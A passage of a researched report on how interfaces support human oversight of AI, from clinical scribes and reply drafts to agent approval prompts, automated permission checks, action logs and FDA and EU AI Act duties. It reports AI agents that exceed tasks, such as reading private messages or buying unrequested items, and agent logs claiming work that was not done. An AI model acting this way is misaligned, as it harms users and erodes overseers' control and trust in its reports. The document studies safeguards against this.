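Error rates also depend heavily on who counts the errors and how strict they are. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave the same 142 consultations to three commercial scribes and found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. But when the researchers gave their AI reviewers a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors that the reviewers confirmed rose from 9.3%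 to 79.0%. A hospital comparing two scribes therefore has to judge both by the same standard rather than rely on error rates from separate studies.

Clinicians' edits show where they find problems. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 notes that clinicians had edited. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40.0% of edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%. Only 3.1% involved politeness or empathy.

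*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain these edits through interviews with 30 clinicians who all used the same scribe. Clinicians reported that the scribe had attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient and turned possible diagnoses into definite ones. They also had to add missing statements that patients did not have certain symptoms. If a note doesn't mention fever, the next doctor can't tell whether the patient had no fever or nobody asked.

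### Showing the evidence and the gaps

Linking each statement in a draft to its source would help reviewers check the draft. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that reported a patient's "moderate" heart valve narrowing as "severe". A link to the original report would let a physician find this mistake in seconds. Without one, they might have to search the whole record.

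In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports that paired text with charts. They said the pairing helped them check each section, but they rated how easily they could find information at 5.08 out of 10, where 5 meant no different from their usual practice. The drafts saved no time, because the physicians still had to verify everything. The ratings can't show whether the pairing helped them catch more errors.

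Links don't show what a draft leaves out. To show omissions, software would have to list the facts in the conversation or record and mark those missing from the draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could find such omissions, using pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error.

AI checkers first scored each note against the transcript. When the flawed note contained added or altered facts, the checkers scored it lower than the correct version in 79–94% of pairs. When it contained omissions, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Asking a second model whether anything is missing is therefore of very little use.

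The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. If 180 of 1,000 notes had omissions, as in the California pilot, the second version would flag about 66 of them, miss 114, and wrongly flag about 51 complete notes. Those flags could be useful, but the interface shouldn't describe an unflagged note as complete.

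A list of everything the draft left out would also be too long to read, because a good note leaves out many details on purpose. The software could list the most important omissions first, but it needs clear criteria for importance. When Fox's team had two models grade the importance of facts without written criteria, the models agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Written criteria raised agreement considerably. Clinicians could write such criteria for their own specialty, starting with the details that scribes tend to omit. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that these were most often patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms.

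Fox and colleagues tested how well software finds omissions, but not whether showing clinicians those omissions helps them write better notes. Even a perfect list would not have helped the woman with nausea if pregnancy was not in her record. For cases like hers, Seegmiller and colleagues suggest prompting clinicians with topics to consider instead of drafting the text. A prompt to ask about other causes of nausea would leave the physician to decide what to write. The researchers have not yet tested this idea.

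### Making corrections easy and reversible

Interfaces could also separate clinical facts from courtesies. In Lee (2025), *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, two physicians assessed 201 portal drafts from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They found strengths in building rapport in 43% of drafts and weaknesses in 17%. For delivering information, they found strengths in 21% and weaknesses in 44%. Newer models will have improved on these numbers, but reviewers still have more reason to check clinical facts, such as doses, than courtesies.

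A portal could therefore show the clinical statements first, as a short list, and add the greeting and sympathetic phrases such as "I'm sorry you're feeling unwell" after the clinician approves the list. Reassurance such as "I'm glad it's nothing serious" would have to be on the list, because it is a diagnosis and a patient may act on it. Lee's results support directing attention to the facts, but the study didn't test this layout.

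Correcting a statement should be as easy as possible. A reviewer could click on a sentence to delete it, turn it into a question or ask the AI to rewrite it. Clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed wanted to request targeted rewrites and to avoid copying and pasting between systems. The interface should highlight every change in a rewrite, because a model asked to shorten one paragraph might also alter a dose in another. A button to start from a blank page should be as prominent as the button to use the draft.

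Keeping each version makes these corrections easier to understand later. If a signed note contains a wrong dose, the hospital can see whether the AI or the clinician introduced it. The hospital can also look for mistakes that many clinicians correct. Guo and colleagues could do this only because the hospital had kept both the drafts and the final notes. Reviewers can also try a rewrite, knowing they can go back to the earlier version if the new one is worse.

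Clinicians can easily undo a mistake before a message goes out, but they can't undo it once the patient has read the message. A portal could hold non-urgent replies for a minute so clinicians can recall them. After that, it should help the clinician send a correction that names the mistake and tells the patient what to do instead. Silently replacing the old message would be dangerous, because a patient who has already acted on it may never look again. Corrections to a visit note should also be made in any referral letter or summary that repeats the error.

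These recommendations are based on how the errors arise. The studies above of portal drafts and visit notes did not compare interfaces with and without easy rewriting, version history or undo, so a team should measure whether each feature helps its own reviewers.

### Letting patients report and contest errors

Patients can catch some errors that clinicians miss. A patient who reads a visit note will know it is wrong if it attributes their spouse's transplant to them or lists a medicine they stopped taking last year as current. But the parent of a child with ketoacidosis may be unable to tell that a diagnosis of "stomach bug" is wrong.

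A portal should ask patients about things they know. "Did we get your symptoms and medicines right?" is more useful than "Was this reply accurate?" Patients could select the sentence that is wrong and explain the problem, and the portal could send the report, with the original message and the draft, to someone who can correct the record. It should also tell patients to phone or seek emergency care if their symptoms are getting worse, because it may be hours before anyone reads the report.

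Reporting a wrong fact is different from contesting a judgment. A patient told they don't need an appointment may accept every fact in the reply and still disagree. They need a way to ask a clinician to reconsider, preferably without relying on the same draft. In both cases, the portal should tell the patient who will respond and when, and later what changed.

Patients can't report mistakes they don't notice, so having few reports doesn't show that the drafts are safe. Each confirmed report can still help the clinician who approved the draft, because they may otherwise never learn of the error.

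### Why reviewers need to see the effect of their corrections

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's work without learning what their corrections achieved. For three months, they reviewed its conversations with 159 students in a statistics course, and each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The comments didn't change the assistant at first because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before students saw the results.

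The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see what it achieved. One said that tutors "don't know whether it helps". Another called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What it offered tutors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | A choice of which conversations to review | Made the work less monotonous |
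| Peer sharing | A page for discussing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Comments on their own reviews | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
| Change in the assistant | New instructions for the AI, based on their comments | Gave the work a clearer purpose, but happened only once |
| Save for later | A way to return to a conversation | Tutors discussed it little, though one used it to consult colleagues |
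| Student messaging | A way to write to a student directly | Allowed targeted corrections, but students could not reply |

The tutors valued the filter and peer sharing most. After the changes, seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher, and the eighth rated it the same. But all except one rated their sense of connection to others the same or lower, even though they praised peer sharing in discussion. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new feature made tutors more aware of how little contact the task gave them.

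The evidence is limited because the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of term, and received all six changes at once. The study also covers their experience of the work and doesn't show whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

Still, it plausibly explains why reviewers lose motivation. If a careful correction and a careless one have the same visible result, the extra effort seems wasted. Reviewers also can't learn which of their corrections were right, and earlier experiments suggest that such feedback may help people work better with AI. The tutors still doubted their impact after the single change to the assistant. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this doubt if the organisation doesn't act on reviewers' corrections.

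The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that what they had treated as a problem in one conversation seemed to be the opposite in another. Peer sharing could reveal such disagreements, but the teaching team still had to decide how the assistant should behave. A clinic faces the same choice when one physician deletes advice on what to do if symptoms worsen and another always adds it.

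Clinicians who correct a note can see that the note is now right, but they may have to make the same correction the next day. A hospital could group repeated corrections, assign someone to investigate them and tell the clinicians what happened. For example, a physician might learn that 12 colleagues had corrected the same dosing error and that the supplier had fixed it on Tuesday. If the supplier hasn't fixed it, the physician should learn that, who is responsible and when to expect an answer.

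## Designing approvals and logs for agents that act

An agent may send a message before anyone notices a mistake that a clinician could have corrected in a draft. Suppose a clinic's receptionist asks an agent to move a doctor's 40 Friday appointments to the following week, except urgent referrals. The receptionist can check the agent's plan before it starts, approve each action as it happens, or review the result using the *action log*, the record of steps and reasons that an agent shows its user.

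| Point of checking | What the receptionist can judge | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Whether the agent has interpreted the request correctly and its assumptions fit the clinic | Facts the agent never looked up, and whether it will follow the plan |
| Each action | Whether a single step, such as sending a message, is acceptable | How the step combines with earlier ones, such as whether the mailing list includes urgent referrals |
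| The result and action log | Whether the new calendar looks right | Small errors in a long record, and anything the agent left out |

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers used all three checks, and also limited what an agent could do before giving it a task. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. People with less experience would probably find overseeing agents harder.

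Limits set in advance are useful but incomplete. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that did more than expected without leaving the workspace they had permission to use. An agent with permission to edit the clinic's calendar could likewise make unexpected changes to next month's appointments.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before each action that could have consequences. People pay less attention to these requests as they answer more of them, an effect called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve.

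Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% doesn't show that users were careless. Plans also contain more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to ask for a change. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

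Only 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. An automated check, which uses an AI model to review each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

The automated check stopped 937 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught only six of the ones it missed, so using both checks would have raised the total only to 943.

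Anthropic ran this study on a product it sells. The testers worked in a test environment, and they might have been more careful with their own projects. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't show how consistently any one person reviews commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how it chose when the command appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they could account for part of the decline.

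A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones, so the false alarm rate matters too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the same system, reports that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. The high catch rate therefore probably doesn't come from indiscriminate blocking.

Figures from real use also favour the automated check but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different tasks, and an AI model graded the harm.

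Smaller studies also suggest that people often stop reading prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports involved both problems.

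A long record of approvals is a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. Software that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat these approvals as a sign of growing trust and ask even less often about actions the user never considered.

### What an approval prompt should show

Even users who aren't fatigued can't judge an action from a prompt that omits its consequences. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most informative displays accompany plans and file edits, while prompts for single commands, which users see most often, show the least.

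In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much improved approval prompts could help. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs and asked each to approve or deny 12 actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
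| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved unsafe actions 7.9 percentage points less often with this format than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more.

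In the consequence design, the approval prompt shows the user's restriction in their own words, the exact action, its combined effect with earlier steps, and links to the evidence. In the clinic, a bare prompt might read "Send 40 messages?" A better one would quote the instruction to leave urgent referrals alone and show that the messages would move 40 appointments, three of them urgent, so the receptionist could see the conflict without searching the log.

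Reading such a prompt takes about twice as long as reading a bare one, so designers can't simply add the information to every request. At the speeds in the experiment, 200 bare prompts would take about 54 minutes to read, and 20 fuller ones about 11. People may also pay less attention in real use, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe.

### Fewer checks, placed where they matter

Designers can reduce the number of prompts by asking users to check several steps at once. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks at intervals during a task with a single check at the end. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, which reduced the average time to complete a task by 13.5%. Checking every step would prevent errors from spreading but could take as long as doing the task by hand.

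A simple calculation shows how to choose the interval. Let $c$ be the time a check takes, $p$ the chance that a step goes wrong, $r$ the time needed to redo a step, and $k$ the number of steps between checks. When something goes wrong, the agent has to redo about half of those steps on average. The extra time per step is then roughly

$$\frac{c}{k}+\frac{p\,r\,k}{2},$$

which is lowest when

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{p\,r}}.$$

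If a check takes 30 seconds, redoing a step takes 60 seconds and one step in 20 goes wrong, the best interval between checks is about four or five steps. If the agent is ten times more reliable, so that one step in 200 goes wrong, the best interval only triples, to about 14 steps.

The calculation assumes that users notice every error and that the agent can redo any step. The clinic's agent can redraw a calendar but can't unsend 40 messages, so it should ask for approval just before sending them, even if the last check was recent.

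Designers can make more of the work reversible so that fewer steps need approval in advance. The agent could prepare the new calendar as a copy, save the messages as drafts and move deleted files to a recoverable folder. According to Anthropic, Claude Code already lets the agent edit files within a project without a separate check because developers can review those edits through version control, which records each change.

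Prompts can also show whether an action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. An undo button helps only if someone notices the mistake early enough for undoing it to solve the problem. Restoring the old calendar on Monday doesn't help a patient who missed an urgent appointment on Friday.

### Reviewing a plan before authorising it

Users can correct a plan before the agent acts on it, but they may still read it superficially. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. One practitioner said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

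Practitioners could usually check whether the agent had understood their request, but they had more trouble telling whether its plan would work. One plan depended on a connection that a network restriction blocked. The restriction appeared only in another team's documentation, so nothing in the plan looked wrong.

Felder and colleagues designed Waypoint to make such gaps easier to see. It turns the plan into a document that lists what the agent inspected and what it couldn't reach. Each assumption comes with its evidence, a planned test or an "unsupported" label. The plan also gives the main decisions, the alternatives the agent rejected and the criteria for finishing each stage. Developers can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a test, then send the plan back for revision before approving the work.

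In a controlled study, 16 developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising a plan | 18.0 min | 8.2 min |
| Separate requests, questions and comments | 83 | 54 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
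| Requests about what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

Developers spent more of their effort on what the software should do and how to verify it. They were more willing to let the agent proceed, but scored no better on a comprehension quiz. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing software, so it may have missed improvements in their understanding of the plan. Even so, designers shouldn't treat users' willingness to approve a plan as evidence that they understand it.

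With Waypoint, the agents followed more of the developers' requests, but this may not be due to better review. Waypoint also instructed the agent to check each criterion as it worked and record the evidence. Six of the seven requests that agents failed to follow in ordinary plan mode concerned planned tests, final verification or delivering the work in stages, steps that such instructions would encourage.

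The researchers' tests of the finished features didn't show a benefit from either kind of plan, because all 32 planned versions passed and so did 16 versions that agents built without a plan. But one version passed every test even though it lacked the planned web and mobile features. Passing tests therefore shouldn't be treated as a guarantee, although some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated them as one.

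Ten extra minutes of planning would be too much for a small correction but may be worthwhile for a large or risky change. In the clinic, a useful plan would include the agent's assumption that every follow-up visit can wait a week. The receptionist may know that some patients need their stitches out on Friday, and can correct the assumption before the agent moves any appointments.

### What people miss in action logs

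After the agent finishes, the log should help users find mistakes that the result alone doesn't reveal. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that can browse the web, run code and work with files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with agents.

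In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could inspect the agent's plan, actions and screenshots. Participants and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. Participants found the logs long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, which only three participants noticed.

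The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, text with citations, and a list of requirements and assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the list. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The list also took the longest to review.

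Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. But a flowchart shows that the method makes sense without showing how well the agent carried it out. An agent can visit the right website, take sensible steps and still copy the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the ordinary log and linked each one to the relevant steps and screenshots. The interface showed whether the agent had met each condition of the request and which choices it had made without asking. A new group of 12 participants used both this design and the ordinary log.

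| | Ordinary log | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign seems to have helped people find errors faster, though the interval for this effect included zero. It didn't help them find more errors. The results imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small difference in accuracy came from two right answers they rejected with the ordinary log. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new design. Sources similarly raised people's confidence in wrong answers in an earlier experiment.

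The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The researchers prepared the list by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. In the first study, one participant's log listed three items in the shopping cart when there were two, and the participant believed it. A log should therefore draw on the shopping cart or the calendar itself wherever possible, and label anything based only on the agent's report.

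An agent's assumptions are worth showing, even though the redesign didn't clearly improve accuracy, because sometimes only the user can judge them. The aquarium charges Washington residents a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this assumption. If the interface had shown it beside the price, a resident could have corrected it immediately.

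The clinic's log could begin with the receptionist's request and show how much of it the agent completed. The calendar might show that 37 of the 40 appointments had moved and three urgent referrals had stayed on Friday. The messaging system might show that two of the 37 messages hadn't arrived. Below this, the log would list the agent's assumptions and make the full sequence of steps available. The receptionist would know to phone two patients without reading through a record of hundreds of clicks.

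### The case for and against automated approval

Since people catch so few dangerous commands, designers may want an automated check to decide which actions need human attention. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this the default in Claude Code. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval.

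A careful reviewer may do better than the automated check. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

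Automated approval also raises a question of consent, because users may have to live with the results of actions they never saw or chose. And when one company builds both the agent and the automated check, the two may make the same mistakes. People seem to share some of these worries. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of 16 participants said they would use automated approval only for low-stakes tasks.

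But few people review requests carefully. The testers approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission prompts turned off, according to Anthropic. For those users, an automated check adds protection. Clicking "approve" without reading the request also isn't meaningful consent.

This reply is persuasive for routine commands, where prompts are frequent and attention is low. It is weaker for consequential actions, because the experiment didn't test how well people review rare, informative requests. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones a business depends on. It is sensible to screen routine actions automatically and always ask a person about a short list of serious ones.

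Asking a person to approve an action doesn't ensure a good decision, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or require approval for four kinds of action.

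| | Approve every action | Automated screening | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Automated screening removed nearly half the prompts and referred all seven unrequested actions to the user. Users approved almost half of those actions, so fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably more careful. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since most participants were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight. But of those in the screening group who were asked to let it read private messages, 43% agreed. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was again a poor measure of protection.

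The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still got a prompt, which they often approved. A rule forbidding access to private information would have blocked both of the agent's attempts to read it and left the task unaffected, but only ten of 35 people chose one. When users already know what an agent must not do, the interface should encourage them to forbid it outright. The receptionist has already said to leave urgent referrals alone, so the calendar software doesn't need to ask again before refusing to move them.

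## Meeting legal duties on oversight and reviewable advice

In the United States, an interface that lets doctors review a tool's advice can help keep the tool from counting as a medical device. In the European Union, the AI Act will require high-risk systems, including many medical ones, to have an interface through which a person can understand, override and stop them.

### The American exemption

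The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long regulated some medical software as a device. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), software companies feared that the agency was about to regulate much more of it and pressed Congress for clarity. Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removes some decision support from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

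1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of measurements such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

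Software that fails any of the four conditions can still be sold legally, but it counts as a device, so the company may first need clearance or approval from the FDA. Software that meets all four needs no such review, so the doctor's own check becomes the main safeguard.

### What the FDA wants doctors to see

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not binding, and developers may take another approach if it lets professionals review the basis of the advice.

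For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how to obtain it. A plain-language description should cover the general method, the data behind it and the results of any clinical studies. These recommendations apply even to complex or proprietary software. The output should include the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The software should present the most useful information first and offer more detail on request, to avoid overloading the doctor.

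One of the FDA's examples shows that general information about a tool is not enough. The tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses its purpose, intended users and a summary of its performance. It still fails the fourth condition because the doctor can't see which information it used, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or what most influenced the recommendation.

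In a contrasting example, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure meets the condition. It names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates when the record lacks expected information.

A developer can put much of the recommended information in the labeling, but a doctor may read that only once, if at all. Facts about the patient belong in the output, where the doctor is more likely to see them.

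### Urgent decisions, single answers and patients

In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth condition because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency reasons that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, even if it comes with a clear explanation. The FDA may choose not to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it intends to oversee software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

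The FDA interprets the third condition to exclude software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive instead of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. This protection is less secure than the exemption, because the software is still a device and the FDA could change its policy.

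The FDA's examples include a tool that suggests a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A doctor may have only the software's output as evidence that they are improbable, so a safer design would still show the serious alternatives and the findings that count against them.

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts critics' complaints that the 2022 version imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA commissioner wanted to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. It also notes that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

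Software that advises patients or caregivers falls outside the exemption because the third condition covers only recommendations to health care professionals. This limit also fits the purpose of the fourth condition, since most patients lack the knowledge to review the basis of a diagnosis. The same model, with the same explanation, could therefore be exempt when it advises a nurse but count as a device when it advises the nurse's patient. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software, so not every health app needs its approval.

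### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, usually the company that develops a system, and the *deployer*, such as the hospital that uses it. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, and any foreseeable risks to health. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups.

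*Article 14*, in the same European Commission text, concerns the people who oversee the system. The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that they can do this effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
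- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe halt

The provider can build human oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26 separately requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

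For most systems, Article 14 requires that a person be able to check the output, but does not require anyone to check it. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage, is an exception because two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

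### When the European duties start

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 of the Act without changing what they require. It did so after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

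According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. Systems already on the market get a grace period, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes its scope.

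A diagnosis tool will usually fall under the later date. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that AI is high-risk if it is both a medical device, or a safety component of one, and part of a device that needs an independent conformity assessment. Diagnostic software usually needs this assessment.

The duties could still change before August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, and very few of the Act's provisions would then apply to them directly, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's proposed revisions largely keep the Commission's wider reform of device law.

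Even if the move goes ahead, a designer shouldn't assume the oversight duties will disappear. According to the omnibus, laws in that part of the Act will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, including Articles 13 and 14.

### One diagnosis tool under both systems

Suppose a company makes a tool to help family doctors find out why a patient has been tired for months. For a 58-year-old woman, the tool reads her symptoms and blood results and suggests iron deficiency, with an underactive thyroid and kidney disease as less likely alternatives. The table shows what the tool's screen would need.

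| Part of the screen | To fit the American exemption | To meet Articles 13 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A statement that the tool is for family doctors assessing long-lasting tiredness in adults, not for emergencies | The purpose, limits and expected accuracy, in the instructions and in a form the doctor can understand |
| Patient's data | The results the tool used, and a note that her record has no thyroid test | Enough to notice an anomaly, such as a result that belongs to someone else |
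| Basis | The guideline criteria her results meet, and a plain summary of how the company tested the tool | Whatever the doctor needs to interpret the suggestion correctly |
| Suggestion | A list, or one diagnosis if the others are highly improbable | No set number |
| Automation bias | No separate warning | Something that keeps the doctor aware of it |
| Disagreement | A diagnosis that the doctor can revise and must finalise | A way to disregard, override or reverse the suggestion |
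| Stopping | No requirement | A stop button or similar control |

Placed beside the suggestion, the note about the missing thyroid test tells the doctor what to order next.

Under American law, a small change to the product could matter more than its interface. A single blood result counts as medical information, but if the tool also analysed the patient's heart trace, it would fail the first condition and be a device. It would also be a device if the company sold it to emergency departments for assessing sudden, severe headaches, because those decisions are urgent.

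The duty on automation bias does not specify a method. A permanent notice would be the cheapest option, but the evidence on disclaimers gives little reason to expect that it would help doctors recognise which suggestions are wrong. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis before showing them the system's suggestion, at least in doubtful cases, would be more promising.

In a tool that only makes suggestions, the stop button could just hide them and leave the patient's record working normally. If the tool could also order blood tests, the button would have to cancel or hold any unsent orders and show the doctor which orders had already gone out.

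If the company builds the tool on a language model, the basis for a recommendation is harder to show because the doctor can't see how the model weighed the results. The company could have ordinary software compare the results with a guideline and display the matches. The FDA mentions AI among the methods a developer might describe, but none of its worked examples mentions a language model, so it is unclear whether the agency would accept such a comparison as the basis for the recommendation.

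### Will doctors review what they can review?

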